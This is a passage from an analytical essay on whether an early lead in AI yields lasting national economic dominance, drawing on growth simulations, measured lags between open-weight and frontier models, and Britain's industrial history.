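| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but hardly changes the share of leads that disappear, because the conditions for growth depend only on the feedback terms, not the size of the lead.

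Of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, 1,942 involved a positive λx. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 from the loop between technology and deployment alone. That loop rarely produces such a gap by itself because hardware soon limits it. β and ρ each average 0.5, so their product averages 0.25, while λxλz can be at most about 0.11 when both are negative. The plentiful-hardware condition for growth therefore holds in most draws, and scarce hardware is the main reason leads stay small.

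Leads driven by self-reinforcing AI also grew faster. In his essay on the results, Sytsma reports that these runs took a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, with some taking only three, while the rest took a median of about 14.5 years.

### Intervening after the leader has pulled ahead

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once it was clearly behind. In each of the hundredfold runs, he found when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's, changed the parameters to represent a policy, and reran the remaining years.

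*Full-stack denial* stands for restrictions on the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20 percent, makes the hardware bottleneck 40 percent tighter, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. *Ecosystem containment* stands for measures such as procurement rules and technical standards that keep the leader's AI out of third countries. At medium strength, it cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. These changes are one and a half times as large in the strong versions and half as large in the weak versions.

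| Share of hundredfold gaps avoided by year 20 | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-reinforcing AI | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, self-reinforcing AI | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, no self-reinforcing AI | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, no self-reinforcing AI | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When strong denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if AI was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

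Denial works so well against a lead that depends on accumulation because it weakens several links of the feedback loop at once, and the loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. In the flywheel scenario, βμ is 0.09 before the policy, against a threshold of 0.02, and the log gap grows by about 15 percent a year. After strong denial, βμ is 0.044 against a threshold of 0.042, and the log gap grows by less than 1 percent a year.

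The policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion in large part because they are small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.50. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.19 leaves the lead growing almost as fast as before. A policy that stopped self-reinforcing progress altogether might do much better, but these simulations do not include one. The high success rates without self-reinforcing AI come from only about 80 runs.

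Acting sooner helps. When strong denial began early, it prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-reinforcing AI. In the essay, Sytsma goes further and finds that weaker measures taken early beat stronger ones taken late. But the simulations impose each policy at no cost and do not model how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could cut that rival off from chips.

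### What the frequencies mean

Sytsma says the results are not forecasts, and the frequencies depend heavily on how he drew the parameters. They therefore don't show that the first country to develop AGI has a 50 percent chance of becoming 100 times as rich as its rival.

The most important is λx. He drew it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of the draws, or some 2,500 runs, assume self-reinforcing AI progress from the outset. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, about 5 percent did. (These two shares are arithmetic from his range and his counts. The RAND report does not give them.)

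A positive λx also rules out convergence in this model, so all roughly 840 convergent runs must belong to the second group. The lead therefore tends to disappear in about 56 percent of runs without self-reinforcing AI. Someone who gave self-reinforcing AI a 10 percent chance and accepted everything else would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent instead of 51.

A lead counts as "divergent" if it is growing at all, however slowly. About 28 percent of all runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, and in these the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. If we raise β and μ in the stable-gap scenario by a fifth, the lead changes from shrinking to growing, but its logarithm would take almost 190 years to double. Without self-reinforcing AI, slow divergence is common in the model but overwhelming dominance is not, so the essay's claim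 that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions" is too strong.

### How much of a software lead survives copying

The upper limit for λx comes from a short calculation. AI software has recently improved fast enough to double the value of a given amount of compute every six months, which is about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement matters for technology in the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can:

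λx = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. The half has some support, since algorithms seem to account for 40 to 60 percent of progress at the frontier, but nothing supports the assumption that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. If only 5 percent survived, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and about a quarter of the draws, rather than five eighths, would assume self-reinforcing progress. Evidence on how long rivals take to match new AI models is therefore directly relevant to the headline numbers.

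The calculation also seems to mix up two quantities. It gives the speed at which the leader's technology pulls away, about half a log point a year. In the equations, however, λx multiplies the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster the further ahead it is. With λx at 0.25, a technology lead of 28 percent becomes 21-fold after 10 years. After 20 years, the leader's technology would be more than ten quadrillion times as good, which is absurd.

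One reason for such numbers is that the follower's ability to catch up, λ, is the same whether the leader is 30 percent or a hundredfold ahead. Sytsma acknowledges that followers might catch up faster as the gap widens, since there would be more to copy. Fewer leads would then grow, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite size. Followers could also catch up more slowly as the gap widens, because a much poorer country may be unable to afford the hardware it needs to use what it has copied.

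The two economies also do not trade goods or services. If the leader sold AI services to the follower, the follower's output would rise too, but the leader would earn income that it could invest in hardware. It is therefore unclear whether leaving out trade overstates or understates the lead. The effect of assuming that AI perfectly replaces human labor is easier to judge. In a version by Sytsma where people remain partly necessary, extra AI adds less to output and the feedback through deployment is weaker while AI does only a modest share of the work.

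### Is AI progress self-reinforcing yet?

Since so much depends on the sign of λx, it matters whether AI is already speeding up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. It occurs if the product of three responses is greater than 1:

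(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

This condition is closely related to λx. Neither paper makes the connection, but it follows from the equations. Suppose two countries have the same researchers and chips and cannot copy each other. If the product is below 1, the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than AI's ability to help find them. The country that is behind then improves faster in percentage terms, so λx is negative. Copying would lower λx further.

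Cunningham and colleagues take the response of algorithmic progress to research effort to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, and estimate that the score rises by 6.5 points for each log unit of algorithmic progress. The middle response therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent.

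They estimate about 9 percent. Between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and that of Claude Opus 4.8, the models of the AI company Anthropic gained 16 points. In a survey, its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point. The full product is then about 0.56, a little over half the level required for self-sustaining acceleration. This is probably too high, since the engineers' estimate is likely exaggerated.

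But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising. Research productivity would have to double for every four and a half points to pass the threshold. In a note from METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

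A separate calculation in their paper supports the same conclusion. If AI companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the response of research effort to AI capability equals the share of research spending used to run AI systems that do research, multiplied by a number γ, estimated from older data at 0.15 to 0.3. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would therefore require companies to spend at least half of their research budgets on running these systems. Companies do not publish this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on human researchers and experiments, but rising quickly.

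### What the companies' own measures show

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. According to a later OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At $150 an hour, the cost METR assumes for a skilled person's time in one study, $600 would pay for four hours of human work a day.

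These figures show that researchers at OpenAI find AI worth a great deal of money. But the figures measure the inputs to research and don't show how much faster it produces new ideas.

Anthropic's measures are closer to output, but they have problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20 percent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing existing research is very different from producing new research. Cunningham and colleagues cite two further findings from Anthropic. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. The second finding is more informative, because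 people might have expected to keep the job of choosing what to try next. Neither finding shows how much faster Anthropic's algorithms improve.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. Almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to publish.

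Independent tests have been less impressive so far. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. They started from a March 2026 version that contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun project had already optimized heavily. The models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. Further gains were already hard to make, since people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each additional 1 percent improvement.

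The result fits the argument of *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit. Progress could then come in spurts. Suppose training has two necessary parts of equal cost, and AI improves only one. Even if that part cost nothing, training would be only twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues also think acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, than across the economy as a whole. In the RAND model, λx describes only the technology that raises output, so acceleration confined to such tasks might barely change λx.

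The evidence suggests λx is probably still negative but may be rising. Forecasts from August 2025 support giving less weight to self-reinforcing progress than the RAND simulations do. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8 percent. These forecasts concern a different event over a shorter period, and the forecasters had not seen the models of 2026, but 62.5 percent still looks high.

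### How much income goes back into hardware

If AI progress is not self-reinforcing, μ largely determines whether a lead can grow. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to investing 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year in AI infrastructure. He bases the low end on world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, which was about $410 billion at an annual rate. That was about 0.4 percent of world GDP, and would have been about 1.3 percent of American GDP if American companies had done all the spending.

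Investment has grown since then. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been more than tripling each year. But even double the 2025 spending would come to at most about 3 percent of American GDP. In the stable-gap scenario, the lead starts to grow only when μ passes 0.064, or a little over 6 percent of GDP. By this measure, investment is well inside the RAND range but too low for hardware alone to make that lead last.

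The comparison is rough because μ measures how much faster the leader's hardware grows because the leader is richer, rather than how much the leader spends. If the leader has twice the follower's income, a μ of 0.003 adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of the hardware gap, and a μ of 0.10 adds about 7. Two countries that each spent 5 percent of GDP on data centers might both have a low μ if they would have spent that much anyway.

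Local opposition can also weaken the link between income and hardware. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

At present the link may even run the other way. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their expansion with outside investment, not revenue. If investors expected a country to win, it could therefore build a large lead in hardware before AI had made it any richer. Construction could slow just as quickly if investors changed their minds.

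## How quickly rivals copy AI capability

Sytsma had to guess how much of a leader's extra research speed remains after rivals copy the leader, but there is fairly good evidence about how AI companies copy one another and how long it takes.

Copying narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new algorithm makes everyone's chips three times as productive, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to companies with about a tenth of their strongest competitors' compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

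### What passes to the follower

A follower can learn the ideas behind a system just by reading published research. But the leader can read the same papers, including the ones its followers write, and may benefit more from them. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so the companies that already have the most chips benefit most from it.

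Rivals also benefit from just knowing that something is possible. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computation spent on each answer. Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that even this announcement made such systems much easier to reproduce. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 speculative. A small team of academics also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

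Rivals cannot learn from an announcement which of many possible methods worked. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment. Even a company that knew the full training method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

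An open-weight model gives the follower much more. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model without paying for the training. The developer cannot take it back. The download does not include chips, the training data or the experience of building the model. The leading companies also mostly keep their best models closed. At present the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this channel mainly benefits third countries and, to some extent, American companies.

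A follower can also train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, loosely called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for a company with little compute to keep up, and guesses that distillation can make the company's compute several times as productive. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

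But some abilities pass to the smaller model more easily than others. R1 scores 97 percent on a test of competition mathematics and 72 percent on a test of graduate-level science. Its smallest distilled version scores 84 percent on the mathematics test but only 34 percent on the science test. A follower that wants good reasoning across many kinds of work probably needs to train its model by trial and error in environments it builds itself. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, training on American models' outputs contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3, a very strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

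Staff who change employers take judgment and practical experience that no paper contains. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that trade-secret law can stop them from disclosing particular secrets but not from using their general expertise. He cites a finding that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. China does not necessarily gain on balance, because most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Researchers who do leave must also give up access to their employer's chips and data.

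Espionage could in principle give a rival a complete model, but outsiders know only about thefts that have been made public, such as a 2023 breach in which an intruder obtained internal details of OpenAI's technology. Davidson guesses that spying and hacking account for a small minority of the spread of technology, though he says AI may be an exception. A thief would still need hardware to run a stolen model and people able to improve it, and the copy would become outdated as the leader developed better models.

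A follower could overtake the leader only through independent discovery. A shortage of chips pushes companies to find methods that use less compute, and DeepSeek has found several. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and the companies with the most compute developed many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models.

### Why ten times the compute buys only months

Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and he considers it significant that this advantage has not produced a durable gap in capability. A rough calculation suggests that a tenfold advantage would give a lead of only about a year, even if nobody copied anything.

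Suppose the leader has G times the follower's hardware, and copying makes the follower's hardware c times as productive relative to the leader's. If effective compute, meaning hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software, grows by a factor of g each year on both sides, the follower's lag in years is

T = ln(G / c) / ln(g)

Chips and algorithmic efficiency each roughly triple every year, so effective compute grows about ninefold a year (g ≈ 9). If the leader has ten times the follower's compute (G = 10) and the follower copies nothing, the follower is about 12.6 months behind. If copying makes the follower's compute four times as productive, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold", the lag falls to five months.

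If effective compute only doubled each year, the same hardware gap would produce a lag of 3.3 years without copying and 1.3 years with it. Today's lags are therefore short partly because AI is improving so fast. Faster progress would shorten them further, even if copying became no easier.

### The measured gaps

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to find how long ago the leader's best model was only as good as the follower's best model. Epoch AI does this for open-weight models with its Capabilities Index, finding for each day the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An earlier Epoch AI estimate covers the years before 2026, and another Epoch AI analysis compares Chinese and American models, whether open or closed.

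Two governments have run their own tests. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and tested whether they could carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

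Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects the group's work on the subject, adds two narrower results from autumn 2026. The table's figure for European companies comes from RAND.

| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
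| DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks only | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| European companies and the frontier, 2025 | RAND | 6 to 12 months |

The lowest estimates of the lag use a lenient test for catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 percent of resampled estimates. Requiring it to have the higher score outright raises the lag from four months to six. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That interval is close to CAISI's estimate, which according to Digital Today puts DeepSeek V4 Pro,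 from April 2026, at about the level of GPT-5, from August 2025.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be because outside companies hosted the open-weight models badly during the private tests. Seven or eight months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the United States and China, but Kimi K3 may have narrowed it. When Kimi K3 came out, only two American models outscored it on one widely used index, according to Interconnects.

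### From months to output

The economic gap depends on hardware as well as on growth during the lag. Benchmarks measure how good a model is, but output also depends on how many copies a country can run. Suppose the leader and the follower have the same model, and each copy can do one person's work. If the leader has chips for 100 million copies and the follower has chips for 10 million, the leader has the equivalent of 90 million more workers, even though both countries' models score the same on benchmarks.

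Cheaper models may offset some of this. On tasks that both models completed every time, AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In the same comparison between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5, it paid $0.28 and $12.50. Prices also reflect profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute each model needs.

A small gap in test scores can make a large difference to usefulness. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 37 percent of jobs, and one that gets 99.9 percent right completes 90 percent. AISI's results show a larger gap on longer work. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but nearly seven on the simulated attacks, though AISI considers the attack result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

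Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, even though its benchmark scores had alarmed investors in January 2025. By contrast, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic earns its revenue. The follower's economic gap may therefore close in jumps, when its models become good enough for a kind of work, while the benchmark gap hardly changes. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly objects that a single "distance" between open and closed models hides which capabilities the models have.

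The lag can also look short just after the leader has jumped ahead. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that this matched a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier. But by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

A government planning ahead would need to know how long its companies will take to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the backward-looking gap that researchers usually report, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The two are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same speed. A follower that is six months behind and progresses half as fast as the leader did will need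 a year to reach the leader's present level. Its firms then still have to put the AI to use.

### Can a lead last if each advance is soon copied?

Abiri argues that AI leads are too short to justify giving up safety regulation. On a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. He concludes that rivals will probably reach functional parity within months.

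The mathematics result is weak evidence for this because R1 scores 97.3 percent on that test, so no American model could have led it by more than 2.7 points. Chinese models also did not close the gap after the period Abiri's figures cover. From 2023 until Epoch AI compared the two countries, every model at the top of its index was American, although Chinese companies matched each advance some months later.

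His evidence supports the narrower claim that no particular capability stays exclusive for long. That is enough for much of his argument about safety, since a dangerous capability reaches rivals within months. Relative wealth, however, depends on whether the leader keeps producing new advantages as the old ones spread. A company that is always seven months ahead can charge a premium for its best model every year, even though each model loses that premium within a year.

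### Leaks at human speed

All these measurements come from a period when people still direct AI research. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how quickly rivals would copy AI capability if AI did the research and progress became much faster.

Davidson expects technology to spread widely unless a government makes a large, coordinated effort to prevent it. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell AI services and AI-designed products abroad, and buyers would learn from both. A government could hardly stop rivals from obtaining a single robot or phone to take apart. Foreign companies would also build much of the new machinery themselves, as in his example of the German manufacturers.

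Kokotajlo replies that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, foreign engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expects most leaks to stop, because when AI systems do the research, hardly any people know the secrets and a human spy cannot join the team. He thinks keeping the AIs from leaking would not be hard, and that a less advanced rival would find it much harder to break into the leader's computers.

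Suppose that copying takes τ years at ordinary speed, that the frontier moves at s times its ordinary speed, and that AI makes copying m times as fast. The follower then lags by

L = s × τ / m

years of ordinary progress. If copying normally takes half a year and s is 100, the lag is 50 years when people do the copying unaided. It is 5 years if AI makes copying ten times as fast, and only half a year if AI speeds up copying as much as invention.

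Davidson sees no reason why m should be lower than s. An AI that can invent a product should be able to copy it at least as quickly, because a copier starts with clues. A report from October 2026, listed by Epoch AI, gives this some support. GLM-5.3, a model months behind the frontier, turned published security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. But a security fix points almost directly at the flaw it repairs, while a finished chip reveals much less about how to manufacture another.

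Kokotajlo grants the point for countries with equally good AI, but he has in mind a follower whose AI is six months behind during an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, when AI has sped up the leader's algorithmic progress 100-fold, a project six months behind still lacks AI as good as the best human researchers. That project's m would then be close to 1, and it would lag by decades of ordinary progress.

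This depends on how quickly research accelerates. If AI doubled the speed of both research and copying every year, a follower six months behind would work at about 70 percent of the leader's speed. A half-year copying time would then leave the follower about 0.7 years of ordinary progress behind. Kokotajlo's argument is strong if research speeds up a hundredfold within months, but weak if it speeds up twofold in a year.

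The follower might also use the leader's AI to copy the leader's products. Davidson imagines a German company renting American AI to imitate products that other American companies designed. If several American companies sold AI of similar quality, any of them would find it hard to refuse. Even a monopolist might not refuse, since the copied designs would belong to its customers, but it would have a strong reason to refuse if it also made the products itself. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to keep its best AI for its own use, which would make renting AI much less useful for copying.

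Physical work limits both copying and invention. Suppose copying a machine takes six months, two of which go into building a pilot plant, and AI reduces the other four to almost nothing. If the leader advanced 100 times as fast as usual, the follower would fall about 17 years of ordinary progress behind during those two months. But the leader needs pilot plants too, and it cannot make a century of progress in manufacturing in a year if each plant takes two months. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore more convincing for software than for physical industry, unless the leader can also build much faster than anyone else.

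His point about the number of people who know the secrets is good, but it covers only staff movement and human spies. Rivals could still learn from products and public demonstrations. Automation would also make theft more rewarding, because copying the model would copy the research team, including the experience that a thief cannot take today. The leader's security would then matter more than how few people it employed.

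Even if Davidson is right that rivals would keep copying, a lag of a few months could leave a large gap in output if growth were fast enough.

### What would favor each side

If AI progress accelerates, the gap in capability will be more informative than the lag in months, which shrinks automatically as the frontier speeds up. Davidson's view implies that the capability gap would stay about the same, while Kokotajlo's implies that it would widen. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models at about 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points (range 7 to 11) in early 2026, so it has not clearly widened yet.

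The cyber results slightly favor Davidson. According to AISI, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026, despite rapid progress at the frontier up to February. AISI then saw some of its largest jumps in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match them between August and November. A much longer delay would favor Kokotajlo, although a single delay could also result from a shortage of chips.

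It would also help to know whether followers keep up with companies whose research is mostly automated. If followers still matched new models within months when only a few people knew how those models worked, staff leaks could not have been very important. If the gap widened as AI took over the research, while the balance of hardware and access to leading models stayed the same, Kokotajlo's account would be more plausible.

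The most useful evidence about national wealth would come from physical products. Suppose the leader sells an AI-designed machine abroad and a foreign company builds its own version four months later. If the leader is still selling the same design, the foreign company has caught up. But if the leader has gone through ten generations of the machine in those four months, the foreign company is still behind, and Kokotajlo is right about the case that matters most, even though the company copied the machine faster than anyone could today.

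## Inventing a technology first and using it most

Rivals have usually taken much longer to put a machine to use across their whole economy than to copy it. Britain industrialized first, so it is the obvious precedent for how much a pioneer gains relative to other countries.

### Britain's share of world output

The economist Angus Maddison spent much of his career reconstructing the past output of the world's economies. His figures for the United Kingdom, which then included Ireland, give this picture:

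| Year | Share of world output | Share of world population | Output per person (world average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.3 |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 2.0% | 2.6 |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 2.5% | 3.6 |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 2.5% | 3.2 |

A country's share of world output equals its share of world population multiplied by its output per person relative to the world average. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's share of output rose 3.1-fold. Its share of population rose 1.7-fold and its relative output per person rose 1.8-fold, so nearly half of the rise came from its larger share of population.

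These figures leave out the colonies. Britain and India together produced about 21 percent of world output in 1820, when the East India Company already controlled most of India, about the same share in 1870, and 16 percent in 1913. Conquest added far more to the output under British rule than industry did, but it did not make anyone more productive, and India's own share fell from 16 to 7 percent while Britain ruled it.

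Britain's output more than doubled between 1870 and 1913, but its share of world output fell.

Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) warns that the estimates for years before 1820 rest on weaker documents and more conjecture, but later work also finds slow growth. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* puts British growth per person at 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870. At 0.48 percent a year, a 50-year head start makes a country only about 27 percent richer per person than a follower on the same path.

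### From an eightfold rise to 70 percent

Davidson writes in the Forethought essay that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. In Maddison's figures, the rise is eightfold only if measured from 1500, about 260 years before the usual start date for the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share had already grown 2.5-fold by 1700, before anyone had built a steam-powered factory. Broadberry attributes much of Britain's long rise to the resilience of its economy, which seldom shrank.

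Eight times 25 percent would be 200 percent, so Davidson cannot multiply the American share itself. He multiplies the odds. As Forethought explains in a note, the United States now produces 1 unit for every 3 in the rest of the world. If its output grew eight times as much as theirs, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and the American share would be 8/11, or 73 percent. In general, a country that starts with a share s and outgrows the rest of the world by a factor of m ends with

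s′ = ms / (1 − s + ms)

Multiplying the odds gives almost the same answer as multiplying the share for a country as small as Britain was, but a very different answer for a country with a quarter of the world economy.

The result depends heavily on the start date. The table applies Davidson's method to the rise in Britain's share of world output from different start years to 1870, with China starting at a fifth, as he assumes.

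| Count begins | Rise in Britain's share | Implied American share | Implied Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8-fold | 73% | 67% |
| 1700 | 3.1-fold | 51% | 44% |
| 1820 | 1.7-fold | 36% | 30% |

Davidson's argument works only if the leader passes half of world output. The United States just reaches that threshold with a starting year of 1700, but China does not, and neither comes close with a starting year of 1820. Starting around 1760 would give results in between, with the United States probably a little below half.

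One could object that even these numbers are too high, since the American population will not grow the way Britain's did. Matching only Britain's growth in relative output per person from 1700 to 1870 would raise the American share to just 37 percent or so. But Davidson could reasonably reply that if AI systems and robots can do the work of people, a country that builds them is in effect adding population, and could add it much faster than Britain did.

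The larger difficulty is that an AI leader need not match Britain's multiple. Britain outgrew the rest of the world by about two thirds of a percentage point a year between 1700 and 1870. An AI leader might outgrow the rest of the world by far more, or might lose its advantage within a few years, and we can't tell which from the British record. That record does make a rise past half of world output look much less like something that has happened before.

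### Who caught up and who did not

The economist Robin Hanson regards the Industrial Revolution as the latest of a few transitions between growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a characteristic rate. Output took roughly a thousand years to double under farming and has taken about fifteen under industry. The gains from such a transition can be very uneven, but the inventor is not necessarily the only one to pull ahead. In *Britain Was Too Small*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that Western Europe was the unit that industrialized. Britain gained little on its neighbors, while Western Europe as a whole gained substantially on outsiders.

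Maddison's figures tie relative wealth more closely to using a technology most than to inventing it first. Western Europe's share of world output rose from about 22 percent in 1700 to 33 percent in 1870, and was the same in 1913. China's output hardly grew between 1820 and 1913, and its share fell from a third to 9 percent. Britain, the pioneer, did pull further ahead of neighbors that could copy its technology, but only for a while. Its output per person rose from about 1.25 times the Western European average in 1700 to 1.6 times in 1870, then fell back to 1.4 times by 1913.

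Hanson's evidence comes from a trade model in the *American Economic Review* that simulates the Industrial Revolution under different conditions. Without the Americas, Britain would have grown almost as much as it did, because it could have bought cotton, sugar and timber elsewhere. If a victorious France had cut Britain off from European, African and Asian markets and materials, British income per person would have risen by only 5 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s, instead of 45 percent. An AI leader that stopped trading to keep its technology to itself would face a similar loss, unless its machines could replace its imports.

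The United States had overtaken Britain by the early twentieth century. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry was already 50 percent more productive per worker in 1870, and twice as productive by the eve of the First World War. Broadberry argues that the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly because workers left farming and services improved, and much less because relative productivity changed within manufacturing. The two accounts disagree about manufacturing, but both imply that a country can lose its lead in income even if no new inventor displaces it in the industries it pioneered.

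Some countries never caught up with Britain. Britain's output per person was roughly 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today, according to ChatGDP, a blog on AI and economic development. The 1800 figure relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole, and at market exchange rates today's gap is nearer 50 times. Inventing the new machinery first explains little of Britain's lead, since Belgium and Germany industrialized later and ended up about as rich. The gap with Mali grew because most of Mali's economy went without the machinery for two centuries.

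### Ding's theory of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases a theory of international power on this difference between having a technology and using it. The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which many industries can use and which keep improving as they are used.

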